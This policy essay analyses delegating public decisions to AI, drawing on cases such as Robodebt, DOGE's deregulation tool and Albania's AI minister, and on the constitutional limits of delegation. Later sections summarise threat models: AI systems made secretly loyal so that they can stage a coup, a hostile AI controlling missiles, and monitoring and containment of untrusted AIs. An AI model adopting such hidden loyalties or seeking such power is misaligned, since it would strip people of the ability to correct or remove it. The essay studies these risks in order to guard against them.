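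The simplicity of a rule is therefore a poor guide to whether a function is safe to delegate. Officials should keep making unfavourable decisions under fixed rules until the agency can confirm the facts before each decision takes effect and checks every similar case after a successful appeal. Carney's rulings could have ended Robodebt in 2017 if the government had treated them as evidence about the formula instead of about a few individuals.

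### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority caused similar harm with more human involvement. Until 2019 it made parents repay whole years of childcare benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, over small faults such as a missing signature or an unpaid contribution. A risk model that used nationality helped officials choose which families to investigate. Appeals failed for a different reason than in Australia, because the highest Dutch administrative court agreed until October 2019 that the law required full repayment. The government resigned in January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair. Because officials and judges applied the harsh rule themselves, requiring human decisions would not have been enough to protect these families.

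### Australia after Robodebt

In July 2026, three years after the Royal Commission's report recommended a framework for automated decision-making, Australia's federal government announced that the Attorney-General would lead the development of one, according to Pollock's *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies* (2026). From 10 December, privacy policies must also include key details about automated decisions, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025).

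An independent member of parliament, Kate Chaney, introduced her own bill in September. OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026) summarises it as generally prohibiting the automation of discretionary judgements and requiring risk assessments, explanations, a public register and the ability to override high-risk systems. Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) argues that the danger already exists. For most of a year, she says, an algorithm decided funding for older people's care, and staff could not override it even when it was wrong. The government's later remedy covers only "clearly incorrect" cases. Chaney is promoting her own bill, but her example shows how an apparently favourable decision can harm someone, because an award of too little care is a partial refusal.

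Australian guidance on AI agents sets the level of human control according to the type of action. People approve sensitive actions, such as payments, entitlements and mass notifications, in advance. They supervise other actions as they happen, with the power to pause them, and audit some only afterwards. Including mass notifications among the sensitive actions is sensible because Robodebt did much of its harm by letter. But a single approval can release 20,000 letters, so the person who gives it should first take a random sample of the letters and recalculate their figures from the original records.

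### Mistakes by officials

Human administration is also often slow, inconsistent and wrong. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that states got 10.93% of food aid spending wrong in the 2024 fiscal year, with 9.26% in overpayments and 1.67% in underpayments. The estimate comes from reviews of random samples, which few programmes carry out so thoroughly. Officials' misjudgements did not cause all of these errors, because staff use software and households sometimes misreport their circumstances. The rate also excludes families whom states wrongly refused.

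Inconsistency can matter even more. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag found in *Refugee Roulette* (2007) that Colombians seeking asylum at the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. Delay also does harm. In 2024, applicants for US disability benefits waited more than seven months on average for a first decision.

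AI that makes fewer errors than officials would be an improvement unless its errors are much more harmful or harder to correct, which they may be because a single system tends to repeat its mistakes. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, add that differences in officials' moral outlook help a bureaucracy to question instructions and expose wrongdoing, and that widespread AI could reduce this variety. Robodebt only partly supports their argument because, although Taylor objected, the scheme continued for more than two years. However accurate the AI is, an agency that delegates unfavourable decisions should be able to reverse an error repeated across many cases.

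### Reversing thousands of decisions

An ordinary appeal corrects one case. To correct an error that affected many cases, an agency has to find everyone affected, work out what each person should have received, and pay them what they are owed without waiting for them to ask. Whether it can do this depends largely on what it recorded when it made the decisions.

Suppose an agency makes 600,000 decisions in a year and then finds that it wrongly refused 40,000 people under one version of its rules, which was in use for ten weeks. If its log links each decision to a version of the rules, the agency can list those people in an afternoon. Without that link, it has to reopen all 600,000 files, which at 40 minutes each would take 400,000 hours, or more than 240 years of full-time work. The KEHA Centre must be able to show, for at least five years after closing a case, which rules the system applied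 and where an official took part.

The log also has to include the facts and reasons behind each decision, since the agency can't recalculate an award from the result alone. The reasons are harder to record with a language model, which may decide the same case differently on a second run and give a plausible explanation that doesn't reflect how it reached the decision. The agency should therefore store the model's version, instructions and explanation, along with the documents it read and the actions it took. Schmitz and Bryson point out that digital systems don't automatically create such records or protect them from later changes, so a government has to require both when it buys a system.

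If several agents work on a case, the records must also show what each one did. Suppose one agent reads payslips, another calculates income and a third issues refusals, all under the same login. An investigator who finds a wrong income figure may be unable to tell which agent introduced the error, or which other cases that agent handled. Estonia plans to give AI agents digital identities so that it can track their decisions, according to *Estonia set to be first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (Aldane, 2026).

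The agency needs money it can spend quickly on repayments. If a faulty update could wrongly stop 20,000 benefits worth £3,000 each before anyone noticed, the agency needs access to £60 million within weeks. It also needs current contact details, staff who can handle the cases that software cannot recalculate, and legal power to reopen decisions after the appeal deadline. An agency can rehearse this before it delegates anything by choosing 1,000 old decisions, pretending that they share a fault, and timing how long it takes to find and recalculate them.

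Australia could refund Robodebt payments fairly quickly because it could identify the debts that relied on averaging. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million on 470,000 debts, and refunds began that July. The Dutch authority had to reassess families one at a time, and in late 2020 the government offered affected parents a flat €30,000 so that they would not all have to wait for the result. Australia took longer to compensate people for the harm than to refund them. The 2021 settlement added A$112 million, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle a second class action. OPAX's *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (2026) records that Parliament was still legislating on the treatment of those payments in September 2026, almost seven years after the government conceded Amato's case.

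## Delegating the making of regulations

An agency can recalculate the affected cases when software misapplies a rule, but a badly chosen rule can do harm in every case even if staff apply it perfectly. Rulemaking also usually sets some people's interests against others'. For example, an agency that sets a £16,000 savings limit for a benefit has to decide who will go without it, while applying the limit only requires establishing whether a person's savings exceed it.

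In a hypothetical example, an agency wants to tighten the limit on a poison in drinking water, and its experts estimate the effects of three possible limits.

| New limit (micrograms per litre) | Cost a year | Deaths prevented a year | Net benefit at £4m per death prevented | Net benefit at £10m per death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | £20m | 8 | £12m | £60m |
| 5 | £60m | 20 | £20m | £140m |
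| 3 | £150m | 30 | −£30m | £150m |

The best limit is 5 if preventing a death is worth £4m and 3 if it is worth £10m. Better evidence could improve the estimates of costs and deaths, but it can't determine how much some people should pay to protect others. The totals also don't show who pays. The £60m might consist of £5 from each of two million city households and £500 from each of 100,000 rural ones. The rural households could then reasonably object to a limit that is best on average.

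In one respect, AI can work on rules more safely than on case decisions. Agencies usually publish a proposal and invite comments before a rule takes effect, so someone may catch a bad draft before it hurts anybody. But a bad rule that gets through may last for years, so agencies have good reason to worry about mistakes. They also have good reason to want AI's help, because making a rule can take a lot of work. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air, and had to process 700,000 comments and write a 200-page introduction to the rule.

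### Seven steps

Making a rule involves seven steps, which belong at different points in the order of delegation.

| Step | In the water example | What officials can check | When to delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a problem | Comparing water tests with illness records | Whether a reported problem is real, but not what the AI overlooked | Early |
| Gathering evidence | Collecting studies of the poison | Whether each study exists and supports the claim | Early |
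| Drafting options | Proposing limits of 10, 5 and 3 | Whether each option would work, but not whether a better one is missing | Late, unless officials add their own |
| Estimating costs and benefits | Producing the table above | The arithmetic and the sources | Early for calculations, late for the value of preventing a death |
| Reading public comments | Grouping objections from residents and waterworks | Whether the AI found objections already known to be serious | Early, after a test |
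| Choosing | Settling on 5 | There is no correct answer to check against | Last |
| Giving reasons | Explaining why 5 is better than 3 | Whether the reasons match the officials' own | Drafting only, once officials have chosen |

Which rulemaking tasks to delegate first depends largely on how easily officials can check the work. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) argues that agencies should not use a language model where checking its answer takes as much effort as doing the work. A lawyer can check whether a rule is consistent with one court judgment, but would struggle to do so for all of them. *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* (McLaughlin and Scacchi) describes how the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group, used AI to build a database linking every part of the US federal regulations to the statute that authorizes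 it. This work is easier to check because an official who doubts a link can look up the statute.

An AI that drafts the options can determine the outcome even when officials make the final choice. Suppose it proposes only the limits of 10 and 3. Officials who value preventing a death at £4m will choose 10, because it has a net benefit of £12m and a limit of 3 has a net loss of £30m. They won't learn that the best option was a limit of 5, with a net benefit of £20m. The agency can reduce this risk by having its staff write down their own options before they see the AI's, and by asking affected groups which options are missing.

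The choice of which problems to look for can influence the result in the same way. For example, an agency that uses AI only to look for rules to repeal will not find rules it should add.

### Finding rules to repeal

In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) introduced an AI tool for that search. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* reported that the tool would analyse about 200,000 federal regulations, and that the aim was to eliminate half of them by the first anniversary of President Trump's inauguration. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) had already used it to make decisions on 1,083 sections of regulations in under two weeks.

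*SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), a set of documents released under freedom of information law, shows how DOGE wanted HUD's staff to work. The AI compared each section with the underlying statute and marked in a spreadsheet whether the statute required it. Policy staff and lawyers then reviewed the results, but DOGE told them to treat the proposed deletions as "the default case". An official had to write three or four sentences to justify keeping a section that the AI would delete, but only about one to justify deleting a section that the AI would keep. As in the Polish job centres, disagreeing with the AI took more work than agreeing with it, but here the amount of work also depended on which way an official disagreed.

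The spreadsheet also mixed law with policy. Whether a statute requires a section is a legal question, but DOGE's nine criteria included policy questions, such as whether a regulation burdened small businesses or cost more than it was worth. Legislatures often permit a rule without requiring it, so finding that a statute doesn't require a rule is not enough to justify repealing it.

DOGE promised to cut rulemaking time by 93%, an estimate based on doubtful assumptions. According to FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD*, DOGE assumed that staff now take about 36 hours to review more than 100,000 comments. That is about 1.3 seconds per comment. A former Labor Department employee said the work often took weeks, even for rules the department was trying to issue quickly. It is also unclear whether HUD has written or repealed any rule on the tool's advice. Fox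 Business' *DOGE develops innovative AI tool to eliminate unnecessary federal regulations* reported DOGE's claim that the tool had written "100% of deregulations" at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, but that figure doesn't show that the repeals were lawful or sensible.

In *AI in Government* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders compare the plan with Ireland's revision of its old statutes, which people carried out without a partisan aim. They argue that AI could do similar work, but that DOGE's tool serves the deregulatory agenda of the people who use it. A government elected to cut regulation is entitled to look for rules to cut, but it should defend each repeal as a policy choice rather than present it as something an AI found in the statute.

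Agencies may also be able to repeal rules without the usual public check. DOGE's instructions let staff recommend a "direct final rule" for routine changes. This procedure is faster and is meant for cases where serious opposition is very unlikely. If an agency uses it to repeal a safety rule that turns out to matter, restoring the rule could take years.

### Drafting rules faster

The US Department of Transportation planned to use AI to write new rules. In January 2026 ProPublica reported on a demonstration the month before, where a presenter told more than 100 employees that Google's Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days, and said Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. The document Gemini produced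 at the demonstration looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the regulations.

The department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule, according to an employee, but ProPublica had no results from which to judge its quality. The department had also lost a net of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. An employee who produces a draft every 20 minutes could write 4,800 in a year of 1,600 working hours, while a lawyer who needs 60 hours to check each one could review about 26. Ascher therefore argues that agencies should limit their use of language models to what their staff can review.

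The United Arab Emirates has made a similar promise about speed. In April 2025 its Cabinet approved a "regulatory intelligence" system that would connect federal and local laws with court rulings, procedures and public services, track their effects and suggest changes. At the launch, the prime minister forecast that it would make lawmaking up to 70% faster. Whether that is plausible depends on how long each stage takes. If drafting takes three months of a ten-month process, and consultation and approval take the rest, instant drafting would save only 30% of the time. To save 70%, the government would also have to shorten consultation and approval, the stages at which people can object.

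### Reading public comments

Agencies already use AI to process public comments on proposed rules. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule, according to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). The Department of Transportation uses agentic AI to sort comments and detect their sentiment. But US law requires agencies to respond to significant comments, and counting supporters and opponents does not meet that requirement. One engineer's comment that a valve will fail in cold weather may matter more than 10,000 copies of the same letter.

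In May 2025 the UK government announced the first use of Consult, a tool that sorts consultation responses into themes, on more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Its agreement with human reviewers scored 0.76, where 1 would mean that both had assigned exactly the same themes. This is encouraging for summarizing public opinion, but a tool could get a high score and still miss the few comments on which a court case might depend.

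Checking a random sample won't find those comments either. If 40 of 50,000 comments contain a serious objection and the AI misses four of them, a random sample of 1,000 will probably include none of the four. Ascher suggests running the AI on comments from past rulemakings and comparing its summary with the agency's own analysis, or checking it against new comments that staff already consider significant. An agency could also adapt the seeded-error test by adding 50 known objections to a copy of the comments. If the AI finds 45, it probably misses about one in ten objections.

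Caputo would have agencies organise their responses around groups of similar comments and publish how much weight they gave each kind of comment. Form letters would count as evidence of how many people care about an issue, but not as separate technical evidence. He also proposes that agencies offer the public a chatbot that explains a proposed rule, links to the underlying documents, and helps people state objections the agency must address. A resident of a village with a small waterworks could use it to find the cost estimate for her village and challenge it. Because the chatbot might put her concern in a category where it does not fit, Caputo would still let people write freely.

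### Lessons from administrative law

In an earlier paper, Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, considered how far people should let AI make the rules for AI itself. He compared AI systems with expert agencies, which know more than the legislatures that created them and may pursue different goals. Administrative law has long had to control such agencies without making them useless, and he drew several lessons from it:

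- **Limited purposes.** US law requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it. People should likewise delegate a specific task to AI with clear guidance, and not general authority.
- **Questions that people keep.** Congress must be explicit if it wants an agency to decide a matter of major significance. Some questions, such as the use of autonomous AI by the military, may need to stay with people or under close human direction.
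- **Reasons.** A judge who cannot assess the science can still check whether an agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. AI should have to explain its decisions too.
- **Public participation.** People affected by a rule often know things that the experts don't, and their involvement makes the rule more legitimate. AI that helps make rules should have to consider their comments and answer them.

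Caputo applies these lessons to the threshold at which an AI developer must carry out a comprehensive evaluation of a system's risks. He lists critical risk thresholds among the decisions that people might keep, but also suggests that it could be reasonable to let AI set a threshold if it has clear guidance and an accountable person may accept or reject the result. The two positions are compatible if people decide how much risk is acceptable and AI works out which threshold keeps risk within that limit.

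A quick test could score each new system on its dangerous biological knowledge. The developer would fully evaluate any system that scored above a threshold, and an AI would estimate the effects of three possible thresholds.

| Threshold | Chance of missing a dangerous system | Cost of full evaluations a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 in 50 | £2m |
| 50 | 1 in 200 | £5m |
| 40 | 1 in 1,000 | £12m |

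If people have decided to accept a chance of no more than 1 in 200, choosing 50 is a technical matter. But if they only ask the AI for a sensible threshold and it chooses 50, the AI has decided that a further reduction in risk isn't worth £7m a year. The AI should report the data behind its estimates so that outside specialists can test them, and the public should be able to comment on the acceptable risk before anyone sets it. Independent testing matters even more if the threshold will apply to the AI's own successors.

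### Values laundering

*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* divides government decisions into three types according to how much they depend on values.

| Type of decision | Example | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Many cases under fairly clear criteria | Whether a medical condition counts as a disability | Match facts to the criteria, flag unusual cases and explain the result |
| Technical rulemaking | An air quality standard | Process evidence and make the experts' judgement easier to audit |
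| Choices between important values | How to balance cutting emissions against economic disruption | Show who gains and loses under each option, and leave the choice to people |

Caputo warns that using AI to settle the last type could lead to "values laundering", in which a moral or political choice passes for a neutral calculation. For example, an official who read "no" under "Statutorily Required" in DOGE's spreadsheet might not have realised that the answer was based partly on a judgement about business costs.

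The types are hard to separate because one rule can involve several of them. In the water example, estimating how many people the poison kills is a technical question, but deciding how much to value preventing a death is not. Other value judgements are easier to miss. Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones, and £100m of benefits in 30 years is worth about £41m today at a discount rate of 3% but only £13m at 7%. An AI that picks 7% because many older studies used it favours people who pay now over people who would fall ill later. Human experts can hide value judgements in the same way, so the agency should list every such assumption, whoever proposed it, have an accountable official approve each one, and show how the result would change under the alternatives.

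### Whether US law allows rulemaking by algorithm

Coglianese and Lehr (2017), in *Regulating by Robot*, concluded that US agencies' use of machine learning could "comfortably fit" within existing constitutional and administrative law. They thought an algorithm that only informs officials raises few legal problems, just as other research does, and concentrated on algorithms that determine the result. Their simplest example was the traffic lights in Los Angeles. A red light is a rule for everyone on that street, yet no official can say exactly why the city's system turned it red at a particular moment. They imagined financial regulators adjusting the rules of high-speed trading in a similar way.

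One constitutional objection is that Congress gave these powers to officials, who cannot legally hand them to a machine. Coglianese and Lehr reply that people have to state a learning algorithm's goal mathematically, which makes its instructions more precise than the intelligible principle in many statutes. They add that the algorithm lacks the self-interest that makes courts suspicious when Congress gives public power to private companies.

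This answer is weaker for today's language models. DOGE controlled its tool with more than 8,000 words of written instructions, which left far more room for interpretation than a mathematical goal. The companies that supply the models also have their own interests. Coglianese and Lehr observed that learning algorithms could only predict, so people would have to make the moral choices in a rule or build them into a larger model. A current language model can recommend a limit of 5 and write pages defending it, so officials now have to deliberately reserve such choices for themselves.

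Four later Supreme Court decisions changed the law around this argument, although none of them was about AI.

| Decision | What the Court decided | Likely effect on rulemaking with AI |
|---|---|---|
| *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) | Agencies need clear authority from Congress for questions of major economic or political significance | AI cannot supply authority that the agency lacks |
| *Loper Bright* (2024) | Courts, not agencies, decide the best reading of an ambiguous statute | An AI's reading of a statute deserves no special weight |
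| *Consumers' Research* (2025) | A broad delegation was valid under the intelligible-principle test | Coglianese and Lehr's constitutional argument survives |
| *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) | Congress may not protect the heads of agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission from dismissal by the president | A president can more easily dictate how these agencies use AI |

Keane (2026), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine After Loper Bright*, points out that the Court in Loper Bright left room to read some statutory ambiguities as Congress's decision to let the agency define a term. An agency could still use AI to help it choose a definition in such cases, but a court would first decide whether the choice belonged to the agency.

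Agencies also need to know when a change to the software becomes a change to the law. Coglianese and Lehr distinguish an algorithm that produces a fixed rule, such as a limit of 5, from a rule that adopts the algorithm itself and lets it keep adjusting the limit. An agency with a fixed rule would normally have to repeat the full procedure for each new limit. It probably would not have to if the rule adopted the algorithm, but it might then be unable to explain the limit in force on a given day. Caputo proposes a compromise in which the agency documents each system's purpose, tests and versions, and repeats the public procedure whenever an update is large enough to amount to amending the rule. If a new model would lower the water limit from 5 to 4, waterworks should be able to object before the limit changes.

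Skerry (2026), writing for the advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that the federal government should not use AI in rulemaking at all. A complete ban would avoid values laundering through AI, but it would also rule out uses that officials can easily check, such as finding the statute that authorizes each regulation.

### Whether AI can explain why a rule was chosen

The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 law that governs US rulemaking, requires agencies to make reasoned decisions. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel find nothing in the Act that forbids AI. They expect that a court will probably not ask how an agency used AI if the rule addresses the evidence, the alternatives and the main comments, unless the court has another reason for suspicion. But they warn that, as with case decisions, staff may be unable to confirm that an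 AI's justification reflects how it reached its recommendation. An agency could therefore win in court by giving reasons that played no part in its decision.

An agency can test whether the reasons an AI gives for a recommendation actually influenced it. Suppose the AI recommends a limit of 5 and explains that 3 would cost rural households too much. Staff run the same request 40 times with the original figures and 40 times with the rural costs reduced almost to zero. If the AI recommends 5 in 36 of the 40 runs with each set of figures, rural costs probably had little influence, even though the AI cited them. If it usually switches to 3 when the rural costs are reduced, they did matter, although other things may have mattered too. Staff can also ask the AI to defend a limit of 3. If that defence is just as convincing, the persuasiveness of the original explanation is no evidence of why the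 AI preferred 5.

Even an accurate account of the AI's recommendation would not explain why officials accepted it. Jones and Ünel think an agency is in a stronger legal position if the AI sets out three standards with their advantages and disadvantages and officials choose one than if the AI proposes a single standard and the agency adopts it without further explanation. Offering three standards leaves officials with a real choice if the three include the options they would have wanted.

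Outsiders may also struggle to examine the AI. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, the US rules for buying commercial products are poorly suited to making a supplier disclose how it trained a model. But the agency controls its own instructions to the AI. Ascher recommends that the officials who review an answer also see those instructions, since a leading question can produce the conclusion its author wanted.

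Human officials don't always give their real reasons either. Jones and Ünel acknowledge that agencies often mostly settle a rule before they invite comments, then write the final explanation to survive a lawsuit. But writing can also show authors that their argument is weak. As the law professor Bridget Dooling puts it, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." The officials responsible for the water limit should therefore write one page themselves before AI drafts the other 199, saying which limit they chose, who will bear the cost and what evidence would have changed their minds.

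## Delegating legislative, judicial and other constitutional powers

If an agency gives AI too large a role in making regulations, the legislature can take the work back, a court can strike down a bad rule, and voters can remove the government that allowed it. These remedies exist only while people hold legislative, judicial and electoral power. Delegating those powers differs from delegating decisions about permits or benefits, because some of them determine whether a government can withdraw any other delegation.

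Suppose an AI system runs a country's housing benefits, and officials discover that it has been underpaying one region. The minister orders the supplier to hand the claims back, but the supplier refuses, citing its contract. The legislature can pass a law ending the contract. If the supplier challenges the law, the supreme court can uphold it, and if the supplier ignores the court, the police can enter the data centre. If the minister does nothing, voters can elect someone who will act. An AI system that held one of these powers could block one of these routes but would leave the others open. If the same system held all of them, people would have no lawful way to withdraw it, and probably no practical way either.

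### Five powers

A government can delegate much of the work around a constitutional power without giving up the power itself.

| Power | Work that leaves people in charge | Delegating the power |
|---|---|---|
| Legislation | AI drafts a bill and finds the laws it would contradict | AI adopts laws, or no law can pass without its consent |
| Final judgment | AI decides small claims that a judge can hear again | Nobody can reverse the AI's ruling |
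| Elections and appointments | AI scans ballots that people can recount | AI decides who may stand, certifies the winner or appoints judges |
| Command of force | AI plans an army's supply routes | AI can order or prevent the use of weapons |
| Constitutional amendment | AI explains what an amendment would change | Nobody can amend the constitution without the AI's consent |

A parliament can let AI make some laws and still recover the power easily. If a statute lets AI adjust fuel duty each month within fixed limits, a simple majority can repeal the statute. Recovery is much harder if the AI can block laws, because it could then block the repeal. Even a minority of votes could be enough to block repeal. Suppose a constitution guarantees AI 101 of the 300 seats in parliament, and amendments need 200 votes. The AI members cannot pass a law on their own, but the 199 human members would need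 at least one AI vote to remove them.

Unlike a small claims court, the highest court settles disputes about delegation, and nobody can appeal its rulings. In the housing example, an AI court could rule that the law ending the supplier's contract was invalid. A legislature can often respond to a judgment it dislikes by changing the law, but only a constitutional amendment or a later ruling can overturn the court's ruling on the constitution.

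People can check some election tasks very well. If AI counts a million ballots and reports 52% for one of two candidates, officials can draw 5,000 ballots at random and count them by hand. If they also find 52%, the true share is very probably between 50.6% and 53.4%, which would mean the AI named the right winner. A recount can't show whether an AI was right to disqualify a candidate as a danger to public order. Mistakes in appointments are hard to correct, since a badly chosen judge may affect rulings for decades.

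Command of force supports all the other powers, because a law or an election result has little effect if the people or machines with the weapons ignore it. The power to amend the constitution determines who may hold the rest. Some countries already place a few principles beyond amendment, as Germany does by forbidding any change to its constitution that would abolish democracy. A country could use a similar provision to keep the power to revoke what has been delegated in human hands, though a careless one could use it to make an AI's role permanent.

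### Albania's AI minister

An AI system's official title is a poor guide to whether a government has delegated any of these powers to it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in his new cabinet, responsible for public procurement, and promised corruption-free tenders. Diella had started that January as a virtual assistant on the government's public services website.

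A minister ordinarily takes part in cabinet decisions, answers to parliament and can resign. Albania's constitution reserves the post for people eligible to stand for parliament, and the president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional and protested when Diella's avatar addressed parliament by video. The work promised for Diella was administrative, even though the title belongs to a constitutional office. Choosing the winner of a road contract is a case decision about a few companies, and a government could delegate it without giving AI any power to make laws or remove officials.

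Procurement still needs strong safeguards. An AI system could compare every bid fairly and still favour one company if an official had written the requirements to suit that company, perhaps by demanding experience that no other bidder had. When the government launched Diella, it gave no details of how people would oversee the system. In December 2025 prosecutors had the director and deputy director of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The suspicions don't prove guilt and concerned the officials rather than Diella's decisions, but they show why a government that wants honest tenders has to examine whoever configures the software.

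Rama also announced in October 2025 that each of his party's 83 members of parliament would get an AI assistant to record debates and suggest responses. These assistants have no ministerial title, but they could have more influence on a constitutional power than Diella does. If all 83 legislators relied on the same system for their arguments, whoever wrote its instructions could influence a majority of the 140-seat parliament.

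### The case for placing these powers last

The most direct argument for waiting is that people could lose the ability to act on what they learn. An agency that discovers a fault in a permit system can suspend it, but discovering that the AI commanding the army is untrustworthy helps little unless somebody else can disarm it. If nobody can, the only protection against the AI is its own willingness to give up power, which makes this the most serious form of trust handoff.

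Delegation could also concentrate power in the hands of a few people. *Liberty by Design* points out that companies, governments and armies need human labour, so their workers can make them fail by leaving. A commander with fully automated forces would no longer depend on soldiers' consent. If an unlawful order needs the cooperation of 20 unit commanders, and each independently has a 10% chance of refusing, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12%. An AI system that refused 88% of unlawful orders would offer about the same protection, and a good one might refuse more. But a leader who could rewrite the system's instructions could make it obey every order.

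Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how a leader might gain such control without anyone noticing. The head of an AI company could replace employees with obedient AI systems and order them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty on to later ones, until some of them ran military systems and staged a coup. Delegating command of force last would not be enough to prevent this, because the systems would acquire the loyalty during development, possibly years before an army formally delegated anything. A government would also have to control which AI systems write the software for its weapons, even though that work looks like technical support.

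The argument from legitimacy applies even if the AI is honest and competent. In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher examined the growing use of algorithms to make or shape public decisions. He modelled his argument on David Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Estlund argued that even if some political decisions are better than others and a small group is better at identifying them, this knowledge does not by itself give the group a right to rule. Danaher argued that algorithms pose a similar threat. They may reach better outcomes through procedures that people cannot understand or take part in, and understanding and participation both matter to a decision's legitimacy.

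Danaher considered two responses. People could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose the better outcomes that algorithms could produce. Or they could accommodate algorithms by reviewing their decisions, improving human abilities, monitoring people in power or working in partnership with AI. He doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. A voter who wants to know why an AI legislature raised her taxes, for example, might have to choose between a simplified explanation and one she could never follow.

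Zerilli, Knott, Maclaurin and Gavaghan replied to objections of this kind in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019). They argued that critics often hold algorithms to a higher standard than people, whose reasoning is also opaque, sometimes even to themselves. In their view, AI should have to give the sort of reasons that people give one another, not an account of every calculation. This answers the complaint about opacity well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about participation, because voters can remove a legislator even if they don't know how she reasons. If they could also remove an AI legislature, much of the difference would disappear, so the objection from legitimacy depends partly on whether voters can revoke the delegation.

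### The order in Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, would give AI some of the most serious powers of government and leave the ordinary ones to people. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) from 2030 to 2040. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AI matches top human experts, and use that AI to study alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend.

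In the next stage of the scenario, as summarised in Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), people hand the "sovereignty layer" of government to AIs and keep the "policy layer". They do this once they are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040. The US president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions, but if someone attempts a coup or tries to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, the aligned AI that controls the missiles refuses. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text but speaks only for himself.

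The scenario gives the further future to AI more broadly. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, a co-author answered a question about the epilogue by writing that people "should mostly be handing off to the AIs" by that stage. The epilogue covers matters such as dividing up resources in space, so the comment does not contradict Alexander's account of national governments, but it suggests that human control of policy might be a stage in a longer transfer. *A Short Summary of AI 2040 Plan A* calls the handover by far the most speculative part of the scenario.

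Most of the dangers that would remain after people had solved alignment come from people themselves. A government might break the deal, build AI in secret or start a nuclear war. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, and that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in 2026. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing AI chips. A country might use the other 1.5% to develop dangerous AI in secret, although this would probably take more than a decade. If aligned AIs guarded against these dangers, people could wait much longer to build superintelligence, and Alexander would let them wait until 2100 if the AIs advised it.

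Plan A applies the principle of reversibility to human mistakes. It leaves people in control of taxes because voters can replace a president who sets them badly. Nobody can undo a nuclear war, so Plan A gives decisions about nuclear war to whoever is least likely to get them wrong, which the planners expect to be AI by 2040.

A hypothetical calculation shows how much depends on that expectation. Suppose that human leaders have a 1% chance each decade of starting an unjustified nuclear war, and that an aligned AI would prevent 95% of those wars. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance the AI is secretly hostile and would use the missiles itself.

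| Choice | Chance of catastrophe over a century |
|---|---|
| People keep control | 9.6% |
| Transfer control now | About 2.5% |
| Study the AI for ten years, reduce the chance of hostility to 0.5%, then transfer | About 2% |

The human risk recurs every decade, while the risk of choosing a hostile AI arises mainly at the transfer, which is a serious argument against humans keeping such powers forever. But if ten years of study improve the evidence this much, waiting is better than transferring control at once. If people learned nothing from the study, waiting would raise the total risk to about 3.5%. The calculation also treats the two catastrophes as equally bad, although a hostile AI might do more lasting harm than a nuclear war.

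Alexander describes the AI both as having final say over launches and as controlling the missiles, but these powers carry different risks. An AI that controls the missiles might start a war, whereas one that can only block a launch cannot. A hostile AI with only a veto could still leave a country unable to respond to an attack, and the country's enemies might learn of this.

### What Plan A requires of alignment

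Under Plan A, the expert-level AIs may not be trustworthy when the pause begins, so they work in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying an AI out would take decades. Guards search visitors for storage devices, and AIs from other companies and countries watch for suspicious behaviour and alert human monitors. Researchers first use this supervised work to make the AIs trustworthy enough to study alignment honestly, then have them do tens of billions of researcher-years of alignment research. In Alexander's best case, this produces a new kind of AI that people can prove is aligned, or at least corrigible (willing to accept correction).

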